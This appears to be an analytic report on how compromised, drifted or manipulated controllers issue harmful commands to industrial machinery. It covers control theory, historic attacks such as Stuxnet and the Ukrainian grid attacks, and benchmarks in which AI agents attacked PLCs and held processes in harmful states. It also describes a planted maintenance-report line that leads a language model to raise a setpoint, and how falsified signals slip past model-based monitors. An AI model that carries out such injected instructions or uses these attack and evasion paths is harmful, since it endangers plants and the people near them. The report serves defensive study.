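# How compromised or drifted AI controllers issue harmful commands to machinery

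## How software commands move machinery

Industrial control uses instruments and computers to keep a physical process in a desired state, such as water at a certain depth, steam at a certain pressure or a generator at a certain speed. Engineers call the process or machine being controlled the plant. The controller is the algorithm that turns measurements and goals into commands, and the host is the computer and software that run it. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or breaker, turns each command into physical action. The computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). They run refineries, power grids, railways and waterworks, as well as the heating and ventilation of most modern buildings.

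A controller can cause physical harm by sending wrong commands to pumps, valves and other machinery that work as designed. An intruder may have altered the computer it runs on, its representation of the plant may have gradually become inaccurate, or someone may have fed it misleading data. Some controllers now also learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer, which makes wrong commands harder to foresee.

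### Once round the loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic control cycle. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value for that property, and computes a command. The actuator applies the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures again. This cycle is called a closed loop, and each pass takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. In an open loop, the commands follow fixed settings without correction from measurements. In manual mode, a person issues the commands instead of the controller.

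Water tanks are a standard test system for controllers. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) uses four connected tanks, a common arrangement in control research, but one tank is enough for the arithmetic. Suppose it has a floor area of 10 m². A town draws a steady 0.01 m³/s (ten litres a second) from it, and a pump can refill it at any rate from 0 to 0.03 m³/s. The setpoint is a water depth of 1.0 m, and the tank overflows at 2.0 m.

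Engineers write a loop like this in time steps, numbered k:

x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k]

y[k] = C x[k]

Here x is the state, the set of numbers describing the plant's current condition; u is the command; and y is the set of sensor readings. A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next when u is zero, B how strongly a command changes the state, and C which parts of the state the sensors measure. These are large matrices for a refinery but single numbers for the tank. Let x be the water's height above the setpoint in metres, let u be the pump's flow above the 0.01 m³/s that balances demand, and let each step last one second. Then A = 1, because the water level stays constant when the pump's flow matches demand. B = 0.1, because an extra 1 m³/s, spread over 10 m², would raise the water by 0.1 m in one second. C = 1, because the gauge measures the level directly.

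The simplest rule a controller can use to close the loop is u[k] = −K y[k], where the feedback gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the plant's state. If K = 0.05 and the water is 0.1 m low, then y = −0.1 and u = 0.005, so the pump delivers 0.015 m³/s. Each second the error shrinks to A − BK = 0.995 of its previous value, so it halves in a little over two minutes. Because the pump's output is limited, it runs at full power whenever the water is 0.4 m or more below the setpoint and stops whenever the water is 0.2 m or more above it.

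If the pump sticks at full power, it adds 0.03 m³/s while the town draws 0.01 m³/s, so the tank gains 0.02 m³/s. Over an area of 10 m², that raises the level by 0.002 m per second. The water starts 1.0 m below the rim and reaches it in 500 seconds, or eight minutes and twenty seconds. If the pump sticks at zero, demand lowers the level by only 0.001 m per second, and the tank takes 1,000 seconds to run dry. Any alarm, safety device or operator has to act within those times.

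### From the control room to the pump

A loop of this kind usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its logic and commands actuators. Besides timing, counting and simple logic, most PLCs can run proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which is widely used in industry. A PID controller takes the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change, multiplies each by its own gain, and adds the results. The tank's rule uses only the present error.

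Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) for equipment spread over a region, such as pipelines, power lines or a water network. A control centre collects readings from each remote site at fixed intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in one of NIST's examples) and can send back new setpoints. A single refinery or factory usually uses a distributed control system, in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers, each running its own loop. Operators monitor both kinds of system on screens called human-machine interfaces, where they or engineers can also change setpoints, gains and the control algorithm.

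Loops can therefore be nested, with the output of one becoming the setpoint of another, so a harmful command doesn't have to be sent directly to the pump. Suppose the control room sends the tank's PLC a setpoint of 2.1 m. The PLC runs the pump at full power until the water reaches 1.7 m, then slows it as the level nears the setpoint. The tank overflows after about ten and a half minutes, even though every device on the site has worked correctly.

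Network designers sort this equipment into layers, most often by the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 (the machinery) to 5 (the company's business systems). The levels and AI uses below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. The third column shows how the water tank fits into these levels.

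| Level | What sits there | In the tank's case | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, pump | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC running u = −K y | Small trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems, operator screens | The screen where someone enters 1.0 m | Early signs of equipment trouble |
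| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Years of level and flow records | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing, demand planning | Language models and agents for office workflow and data analysis |

The layers are also a defence. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow traffic only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer in the billing office cannot communicate directly with a PLC. Some sites also install a gateway that physically lets readings out but no data in. Hazardous plants often add a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

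### Three ways a host goes wrong

This report covers three sources of wrong commands: compromise, drift and manipulated inputs. A controller is compromised when an intruder can change what its host computes, receives or sends. Drift is a gradual change in a sensor, the plant, a model or a controller setting that makes the controller's picture of the plant wrong, and it can happen without anyone intending it. A manipulated input is data that someone has crafted to make an intact controller reach a harmful decision.

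All three can end in the same command. Start each time with the tank at its proper 1.0 m.

- An intruder has rewritten the PLC's program, and it sends the pump 0.03 m³/s whatever the gauge reads.
- The gauge has slipped over the years and now reads 0.4 m low. After cleaning the tank, operators refill it to 1.0 m by hand and switch the controller back on. It reads 0.6 m, and the rule gives 0.03 m³/s.
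- A language model manages the setpoint. Someone has planted a line in a maintenance report that asks for extra storage, the model raises the setpoint to 1.4 m, and the PLC again computes 0.03 m³/s.

The pump receives one number, which is within its range and is the correct command whenever the town has drawn the tank down to 0.6 m. The pump cannot tell whether the command is correct, because it has no level gauge, no copy of the setpoint and no record of how the host produced the number. A cryptographic signature would not help, since it would prove only that the host sent the command, which is true in all three cases.

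The outcomes do differ. The rewritten PLC holds full power and the tank overflows after 500 seconds, while the slipped gauge and the false report both leave the level settling at 1.4 m, too high but below the rim. Telling the three cases apart requires a second source of information, such as an independent gauge, a record of who changed what, or a model of how the level should be moving. The remedies also differ. An intruder has to be removed from the host and a bad gauge has to be recalibrated, and neither fix solves the other problem.

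### Unsafe control actions

If the number itself cannot be judged good or bad, engineers need another way to list the commands that could hurt people. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed one called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Its central term is "unsafe control action", which means a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming worst-case surroundings. Leveson and Thomas specify a context because designers would simply leave out a command that was unsafe in every context. The handbook's running example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which is meant to brake on landing but can kill everyone on board if it brakes during a normal takeoff.

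A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the tank supplies a case of each.

1. **The controller does not give a command that the plant needs.** The water is falling and no start command reaches the pump. From 1.0 m the town has a little under 17 minutes of supply left.
2. **The controller gives a command that creates the hazard.** The tank stands at 1.9 m and the pump goes to full power. It overflows 50 seconds later.
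3. **The command comes too early, too late or out of order.** The pump is filling at full power and the stop command should go out at 1.9 m. It arrives a minute late, by which time the water has been running over the rim for ten seconds.
4. **The command lasts too long or stops too soon.** Refilling from 0.5 m to the setpoint takes 250 seconds at full power. Held for 800 seconds, the same correct command floods the site. Cut off after 100, it leaves the tank at 0.7 m and falling.

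The fourth type applies only to commands that continue over time, such as running a pump, and not to single events like tripping a breaker. STPA's four types describe what makes a command bad once it reaches the plant, regardless of whether compromise, drift, manipulated input or something else led the host to send it. A late stop command, for example, is just as dangerous when the host was merely overloaded.

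### Where AI holds control today

"AI in control" can refer to several degrees of authority. An advisory system recommends that the operator raise the tank to 1.2 m, and a person decides whether to enter the value. A supervisory system writes the 1.2 m into the PLC itself, or changes the gain K, while the conventional control loop keeps running. The parameter channel is the route by which an AI agent changes such settings while the plant runs. A system with direct actuation sends the flow command straight to the pump. Supervisory control removes the operator's judgement from between the software's output and the water, and direct actuation also removes the conventional controller.

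Most of the uses CISA lists are advisory. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work in the business layers, often on data exported from the plant. But learned software controls some machinery directly, and the best-documented cases come from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts itself to increase the reward.

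At a chemical plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, the algorithm runs a distillation column. Experienced staff used to work the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not manage the column. The software now keeps the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to heat the column. According to Yokogawa (2023), it first ran for 35 days without a break in early 2022, then resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. Yokogawa reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control, counting the steam that had been used to hold the liquid level. It also reports that the same model kept working after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa says safety improved because operators no longer make manual inputs, but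 its announcement does not describe the safety functions around the controller.

The second, larger deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several of these learned controllers work together there on acid gas removal, which uses an amine solvent to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of raw gas. Yokogawa (2025) describes their control as direct and autonomous but doesn't list the valves or setpoints. Yokogawa trained and checked the controllers on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases. It also connected them to the plant's existing control system, CENTUM VP, so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. Initial company figures show that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. A detailed evaluation is still under way.

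These savings are plausible, but they are only weak evidence about harm. A better measure would be how often an operator or a safety system had to intervene. The ENEOS announcement reports that no problems occurred during the test, and the Fadhili announcement reports a significant drop in manual intervention, but neither gives numbers.

In much of the research, language models act on machinery indirectly, by proposing gains for a PID controller. *When control meets large language models* (2026) separates offline tuning, where the model suggests gains before the loop runs, from in-the-loop tuning, where it keeps revising them based on the results. With the gains DeepSeek-R1 suggested in the paper's offline example, a simulated plant reached its target in under a second but overshot it by about 20%.

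*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models choose a controller's gains, the settings that determine how strongly it responds to error. A set of gains passed only if the simulated process overshot by less than 15%, settled to within 5% of the target and ended less than 1% off it. Two large commercial models passed in 75 to 89% of cases when allowed to correct themselves after seeing the results. A far smaller model trained for the task passed in 94% of cases on its first attempt. These are good results if a simulator checks the gains before they are used. If software wrote them straight into a running plant, even the best model's first suggestion would fall short of the standard in 6% of cases, though the result could be a sluggish process rather than an unstable one.

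Language models may not be the right tool for tuning controllers. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) tested one on four linked tanks with conflicting setpoints, scoring each method by adding up tracking error and pump effort, so lower is better. Plain language-model tuning scored 29.7, worse than the 22.7 from leaving the loop open and doing nothing. Using the model to guide a numerical search worked better, but a decades-old method that computes gains directly from recorded data beat both.

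Giving a language model direct control of the actuator has worked even less well, at least in process control. Shou and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which a language model directly controlling a water tank failed to hold the process steady. When the model instead adjusted a PID controller's gains in the same study, the response improved in normal conditions, but the gain changes became erratic when the measurement drifted. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) proposes a cautious design based on its own tests. A conventional controller stays in charge by default, and the language model is used only when the column has strayed from the conditions that controller was built for. Every proposal the model makes must pass an automatic check. The complete design has not yet been tested.

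Robotics has moved faster towards letting models control movement directly. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes language models that choose among skills a robot already has from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Google DeepMind's system, announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), does both kinds of work, with one model keeping track of the overall job and another moving the arms and hands. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot controlled by these models picked metal brackets out of bins and set them in order for assembly. DeepMind reports a 96% success rate. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, adds that the company has not disclosed the number of attempts or the length of the trial,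 so the figure is hard to convert into failures per shift.

General-purpose language models are also being tested as robot controllers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

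Whether a robot completes its task does not determine whether it causes harm. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate does not carry over to real homes. Still, the harmful command came from a controller that had misunderstood the room, without an intruder or a worn sensor. The same command would have been fine if an adult had been standing there.

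## Controllers taken over by intruders

An intruder who takes over the computer between a gauge and a pump can choose what the pump receives, even if the controller hasn't misunderstood anything. The intruder may also be able to choose what people in the control room see and whether they can still intervene.

### What control of a host makes possible

The simplest attack is to send false commands while the ordinary program keeps running. In the water tank, the rule u = −Ky becomes u = −Ky + a, where a is the intruder's addition. If a is 0.01 m³/s, enough to double the pump's normal flow, the level rises and the controller cuts the flow. The water settles where −Ky + a = 0, at y = a/K = 0.2 m above the setpoint, which is well below the rim. The intruder would have to add 0.05 m³/s to raise the water to the rim. Feedback counteracts commands that are only added to the controller's own, just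 as it counteracts a leak or a surge in demand.

Changing the program removes that resistance, which is why the rewritten PLC floods the site in 500 seconds. A subtler attack changes only the instruction that stops the pump at a high level. The site then works normally for weeks, until the level gets high and the pump doesn't stop.

Operators would notice either attack if they could see the water, but most of them see only a water level reading on a screen. That reading reaches them through the host, so an intruder can hold it at 1.0 m while the tank fills.

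Suppose a passing worker still notices the rising water after 200 seconds, when it has reached 1.4 m and 300 seconds remain before it overflows. If the intruder has changed the passwords or corrupted the software, the control room cannot stop the pump, and someone has to reach the switch on foot. Disabling recovery contributes to the overflow indirectly, by using up the time people had to prevent it.

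### Maroochy, 2000

The sewerage network of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had 142 pumping stations, which a central computer supervised by radio. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the system, and the council had turned him down for a job. Between February and April 2000 he drove around the district with a computer and a radio and sent commands to the stations as if he were part of the network. He did this on at least 46 occasions, according to Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008).

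The unsafe control action was mostly a failure to run pumps when they were needed. Sewage flows into a pumping station's well by gravity even when the pump is off, so a station with a stopped pump overflows without any machine breaking. Boden also stopped alarms from reaching the central computer. The staff saw a new system with pumps that failed to start, missing alarms and stations that kept losing contact. They first took these for installation faults, and engineers spent weeks checking and reinstalling software before concluding that a person was responsible.

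About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. It killed marine life and turned a creek black. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

Boden had legitimate knowledge of the equipment, and the network could not distinguish his radio from its own. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a stranger could have done in 2000, but it shows that an attack needs little physical sophistication when the plant depends on continuous pumping.

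### The Aurora test, 2007

On 4 March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site, wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by changing the behaviour of one protective relay. The relay, a small computer that opens a circuit breaker when it detects an electrical fault, disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it at the wrong moment.

A generator on the grid turns in step with all the others. Once disconnected, it loses its load and speeds up. If it runs 2 Hz fast on a 60 Hz grid, it gains half a cycle in a quarter of a second, so its voltage peaks when the grid's is at its trough. If V is the normal peak voltage and δ is the angle between the two waves, the peak voltage across the open breaker is 2V sin(δ/2), which rises from zero when the waves are in step to 2V when they are half a cycle apart. If the breaker closes when they are half a cycle apart,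 a very large current flows and the grid pulls the heavy rotor back into step almost at once, violently twisting the shaft and its coupling.

Closing a breaker is a routine command and is safe when the two waves are in step, so this was an unsafe control action because of its timing. Generators have protection against badly timed connection, but it doesn't act immediately. Mark Zeller, of the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, put the delay at about 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second, in *Myth or Reality* (2011).

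The generator jolted at each reconnection, threw off parts and began to smoke. It was destroyed in about three minutes, including the time engineers spent checking the damage between jolts. The people watching knew what was coming, so no operator had to be deceived. The test therefore tells us less about a working power station, where staff would be present and an intruder would first have to get in. It is still strong evidence that a relay installed to protect a generator can destroy it, using commands that the breaker was built to carry out.

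### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis of the code by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner, describes two separate attacks.

The older version of Stuxnet closed valves that should have stayed open, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The newer version changed the speed of the rotors. They normally made about 1,064 turns a second, and it drove them to 1,410 for a quarter of an hour. Stress in the wall of a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so this 33% increase raised the stress by about 76%. On another occasion, the newer version slowed the rotors almost to a standstill, which took them through several speeds at which they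 vibrate strongly.

Both attacks falsified the operators' displays. During the valve attack, operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. During the speed attack, the altered PLC stopped updating the figures behind the display, so the screens kept showing a normal speed. Stuxnet also hid its code from engineers who inspected the PLC's program. Iranian staff would have seen centrifuges failing more often than usual, with nothing in the records to explain it.

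Stuxnet probably caused much of the loss of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around the end of 2009, but nobody outside Iran has measured how much. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), by David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond, draws on international inspectors' counts, which showed that Iran had taken about 1,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those installed, out of service. The inspectors did not record a cause, and this type of centrifuge often broke on its own.

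The attackers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, including how its centrifuges were arranged and how their protection system behaved. For years this was the main reason to think that few others could repeat the attack.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for months before they remotely used the operators' own control screens to open breakers at about 30 substations.

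The unsafe control action was an "open" command sent to a breaker whose line was healthy and in use, and the command itself created the hazard. Opening the breaker stopped the current, but no transformer burned and no line fell. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens by itself and could not regain control of it, so the display was accurate but did not help them.

The intruders put much of their effort into slowing the recovery. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could no longer close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers, cut backup power to some of the control centres and flooded a company's telephone lines with calls so customers could not report the outage. Power came back within about six hours because crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand.

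The second attack came shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Software that the security company ESET named Industroyer sent the commands to open circuit breakers without a human operator. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for roughly an hour. ESET's *Win32/Industroyer* (2017), by Anton Cherepanov, describes how the software also wiped files on the control computers, which would have left operators without a reliable view of the substation.

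The hour-long outage seems a smaller result than the 2015 one, though the tool was much more elaborate. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the outage was only meant to be the first stage. The software also tried to disable protective relays, but failed because of a programming mistake. Had it succeeded, operators without a clear view of the system would have restored power by hand to unprotected equipment, and a fault could have destroyed it. Slowik inferred this intention from the code, and nobody has confirmed it.

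### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked Poland's energy sector during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published the following month by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes most of what happened. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the distribution grid because the intruders had damaged the controllers that handle remote monitoring and commands. Many of these controllers still had their factory passwords.

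The wind and solar farms kept generating because the equipment that the intruders broke relayed remote commands, which the turbines and panels did not need from minute to minute. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to risk interrupting generation, though losing all 30 sites would not have made the national grid unstable. The intruders also gained deep access to a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They tried to wipe data across its internal network, but security software blocked them, and the plant's energy supply was not affected.

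A third attack targeted a smaller plant that makes heat and electricity for an area of about 50,000 residents. The intruders stopped several of its PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. CERT Polska took more than three months to analyse the attack and published its account only in August 2026, in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

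In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, the controllers stopped giving commands that the plant needed. The staff saw a turbine stop during maintenance, assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska, which knew about the other attacks, correctly suspected an intrusion.

The outage was short, and customers kept heat and power. Operators reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. This was quick but erased the logs that would have shown exactly what the intruders did. It was also risky, because the intruders remained in the network for more than two and a half hours after the recovery began.

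They had come in from a wind farm, across a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on the network could connect to any other. CERT Polska found this setup to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises plants to treat such a network as no more trustworthy than the internet unless they can verify its security themselves.

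### American controllers in 2026

In the United States, intruders have recently altered safety-related logic in working plants. The FBI, CISA and five other federal bodies described the campaign in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April and updated in July. The intruders targeted PLCs that owners in the water, energy and local government sectors had left reachable from the internet.

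The intruders copied the controllers' programs, changed or deleted parts of them and falsified operators' displays. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without anyone being warned. The Triton malware of 2017 targeted the same kind of protection in a separate safety system. At one site, the altered program kept the logic that downstream equipment relied on but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. According to the FBI and its partners, a few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The agencies do not name the sites or give physical measurements, so the size of the disruption is unknown.

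News reports describe a few more physical effects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports attacks on water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, with lost pressure and flooding. A small British gas-turbine plant was offline for four days in July. The Telegraph blamed hackers linked to Iran, according to Stan (2026) in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

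In a different campaign, intruders used AI to write attack scripts and disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, issued on 19 August 2026 by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies responsible for energy and the environment. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory and program. The agencies think the intruders are studying their targets and testing their methods so that they can cause disruption later. The agencies also say that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write such tools.

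The advisory lists many possible consequences, from spoiled products to injured workers, but reports no case of them. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise reads it as a warning about reconnaissance and testing. Pogorelec cites a May report by Dragos on a second AI-assisted intrusion, in which an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-management interface as a possible way into the control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

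So far, therefore, the attacks that used AI have not been the ones that had physical effects. CERT Polska's account of the turbine shutdown does not mention AI, and neither do the US agencies' findings on the Iranian campaign. These omissions are weak evidence that AI was not involved, because a script does not always show who or what wrote it, and the Polish plant lost many of its logs.

### Why access is not yet damage

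Intruders in Poland had deep access to 30 wind and solar farms but did not stop any of them from generating electricity. This is partly because a changed value in a PLC's memory has to overcome both the plant's dynamics and its controller. Suppose an intruder sets a tank's pump to full power and the PLC replaces the command one second later. The water rises by two millimetres in that second, and the controller then brings it back down. To flood the site, the intruder has to keep the pump at full power for over eight minutes or find another value whose effect lasts.

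*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often AI agents can get from one to the other. The agents attacked four real PLCs from four manufacturers, each controlling a simulated process so that nothing could break. The agents came from five model families: GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each model attacked every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

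An agent began with a network connection to the PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It did not know how to communicate with that PLC, which stored values mattered or what the control program contained. It had 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful condition for 30 continuous seconds, measured by a separate record that it could not see or alter. The researchers had checked beforehand that each process stayed stable when left alone and that a script with inside knowledge could reach the goal, so a failure was due to the agent rather than an impossible task.

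| Furthest point reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped before reading any valid data from the PLC | 98 |
| Read data, but never changed a value that the process used | 5 |
| Changed a relevant value, but did not sustain the harmful condition | 62 |
| Sustained the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Of the 98 early failures, 96 happened on two of the four PLCs, where most models could not work out how to communicate with the controller. Almost every run on the other two got through. Zhou and colleagues call this difficulty "friction" and warn against relying on it as a barrier. In a further test, they put all four processes behind one well-documented interface, and all 60 runs changed a relevant value.

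Of the 142 runs that read valid data, 137 also changed something that the process depended on. The researchers had deliberately left these laboratory controllers open to changes, so a well-configured site should do better, but many of the sites in the American and Polish reports were not well configured.

The 62 later failures came from the process itself. In the hardest goal, which involved four linked tanks, the agent had to raise one tank above 85% while keeping another between 45% and 60%, and adding water to one tank affected the levels in others. Only 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value succeeded. In a heating process, the harmful region began at 130 °C, but a protective function forced cooling above 135 °C, so an agent that overshot undid its own work. There, 20 of 36 succeeded. With a single tank, which needed no such balancing, 25 of 34 did.

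In the single-tank case, the harmful level began at 85% and the automatic recovery at 90%, so an agent could hold the water between the two without triggering the recovery. The processes with several variables had a related weakness. In one, a high level made the controller adjust the inlet and the drain but not the heater, so a tank could stay both too full and too hot. Protection set at an extreme value may not cover harmful states just short of it, or harmful combinations of values that are each acceptable alone.

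Agents were also more likely to sustain a harmful condition when they could see more of the process. For two of the PLCs and three of the processes, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs, this time giving agents intermediate physical measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. Access could not improve, because agents had already managed to read the PLC in all 90 original runs. But among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that sustained the harmful condition rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89).

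Detailed measurements probably help an attacking agent because, like any feedback controller, it uses them to correct its next action. An agent that sees only the final temperature has to guess whether a change had no effect, a delayed effect or an effect that the controller cancelled. If it also sees the heater's output and the state of the loop, it can tell which of these happened and adjust its next attempt. In effect, the attacker is building a second controller around the first one, with a harmful setpoint.

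Human attackers behave similarly. The intruders in the smaller Polish plant spent a week exploring before they acted. Apart from destroying the device they had come in through, their last recorded step inside its control systems was to open the supervisory system, most likely to check what they had achieved. Data that looks harmless to share, such as detailed live readings, therefore has some value to an attacker who can also send commands. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to the readings not automatically include permission to change anything.

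The 75 successes in 240 runs were unevenly spread across the models. GPT 5.5 accounted for 38 of them in its 48 runs. Once it had changed a relevant value, it sustained the harmful condition in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. On these processes, then, the best model tested had almost closed the gap between access and effect that looks wide in the totals. It was still not fully dependable, succeeding at least once on all 16 combinations of PLC and process but in all three attempts on only nine.

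A real attack would be harder in several ways. The agents started with a connection already in place, no operators were present to notice a hot tank, and each plant had only one controller. A simulated process also has no parts that wear, jam or break, so these results are weak evidence about damage. On the other hand, 30 seconds of high temperature is a modest goal, and stronger models have appeared since.

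Other tests cover earlier stages of an attack. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in 18% to 32%. Nobody carried out the plans. Given the PLCBench results, a high score is best taken as a measure of the attacker's preparation, since an agent can have a sound plan and still fail to hold four tanks at the required levels.

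Booz Allen, a US consulting and defence contractor, tested the longest stretch of the attack path. It built an isolated mock factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Pogorelec reported in October 2026 that AI models achieved all eight attack goals the firm had set, starting with only the network's boundaries and no engineering documents. In one run, a model got through the outer defences and was acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In other runs, models took over a control-room display, found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, and took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

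Ordinary defences slowed the models and sometimes stopped a particular command, but the models often found another way. One controller at first rejected an instruction to stop, and a setting on the equipment itself blocked a remote motor start. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions. A skilled engineer could have done the same but would have taken longer.

Booz Allen sells protection against attacks of this kind, so its measure of success deserves a close look. According to ExecutiveBiz, it launched a product that lures attacking AI systems towards decoys alongside an earlier report on the threat. Its result of eight goals out of eight doesn't show how many attempts each goal took, whereas PLCBench counts every failed run. The two results are compatible because Booz Allen tested whether models could reach machinery and move it, while PLCBench tested whether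 they could hold a process in a harmful state against a working controller. Moving a robotic arm is a physical effect, but it becomes harmful only if someone is within reach or the arm strikes something. Booz Allen's rules also made the models wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened, so the 16 minutes measure how fast a model got into position to act.

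## Harmful signals that monitors do not flag

An intruder can falsify a water level, but to avoid detection, the false level has to agree with the other signals in the control loop. For example, suppose a pump running at full power should raise the water by 0.12 m in a minute. If the gauge shows no change after that minute, either the gauge is wrong or the water is going somewhere else. Model-based monitors compare the expected and measured levels at every time step. They catch many faults and crude attacks, but they have to tolerate small mismatches, and a small error that lasts long enough can lead to a flood.

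### How a model-based monitor works

The monitor runs a copy of the plant's equations in software, which engineers call an observer. It receives the same commands and readings as the controller and keeps an estimate of the plant's state, written x̂:

x̂[k+1] = A x̂[k] + B u[k] + L r[k]

r[k] = y[k] − C x̂[k]

The residual r is the difference between the sensor reading and the model's prediction. The observer gain L sets how much of that difference goes into the next estimate. If L were zero, small errors in the model could accumulate until the estimate was useless. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, an observer whose gain they calculate from the amount of random noise in the plant and its sensors.

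If L = 0.1 for the tank, the observer corrects its estimate by a tenth of any mismatch each second. When the gauge suddenly slips by 0.4 m, the residual jumps to 0.4 m, then shrinks to 0.36 m, then 0.324 m. After half a minute it is below 0.02 m, although the gauge is still wrong by 0.4 m. The monitor has to raise the alarm before the observer adapts to the error.

Real readings contain noise, so the residual is never exactly zero and the monitor needs a rule for when it is too large. For one sensor, the chi-squared test computes z = r²/σ², where r is the residual and σ is its standard deviation in normal operation. For several sensors, the formula is z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where the matrix Σ also accounts for how their residuals vary together. The monitor tests each step separately and raises an alarm when z exceeds a limit.

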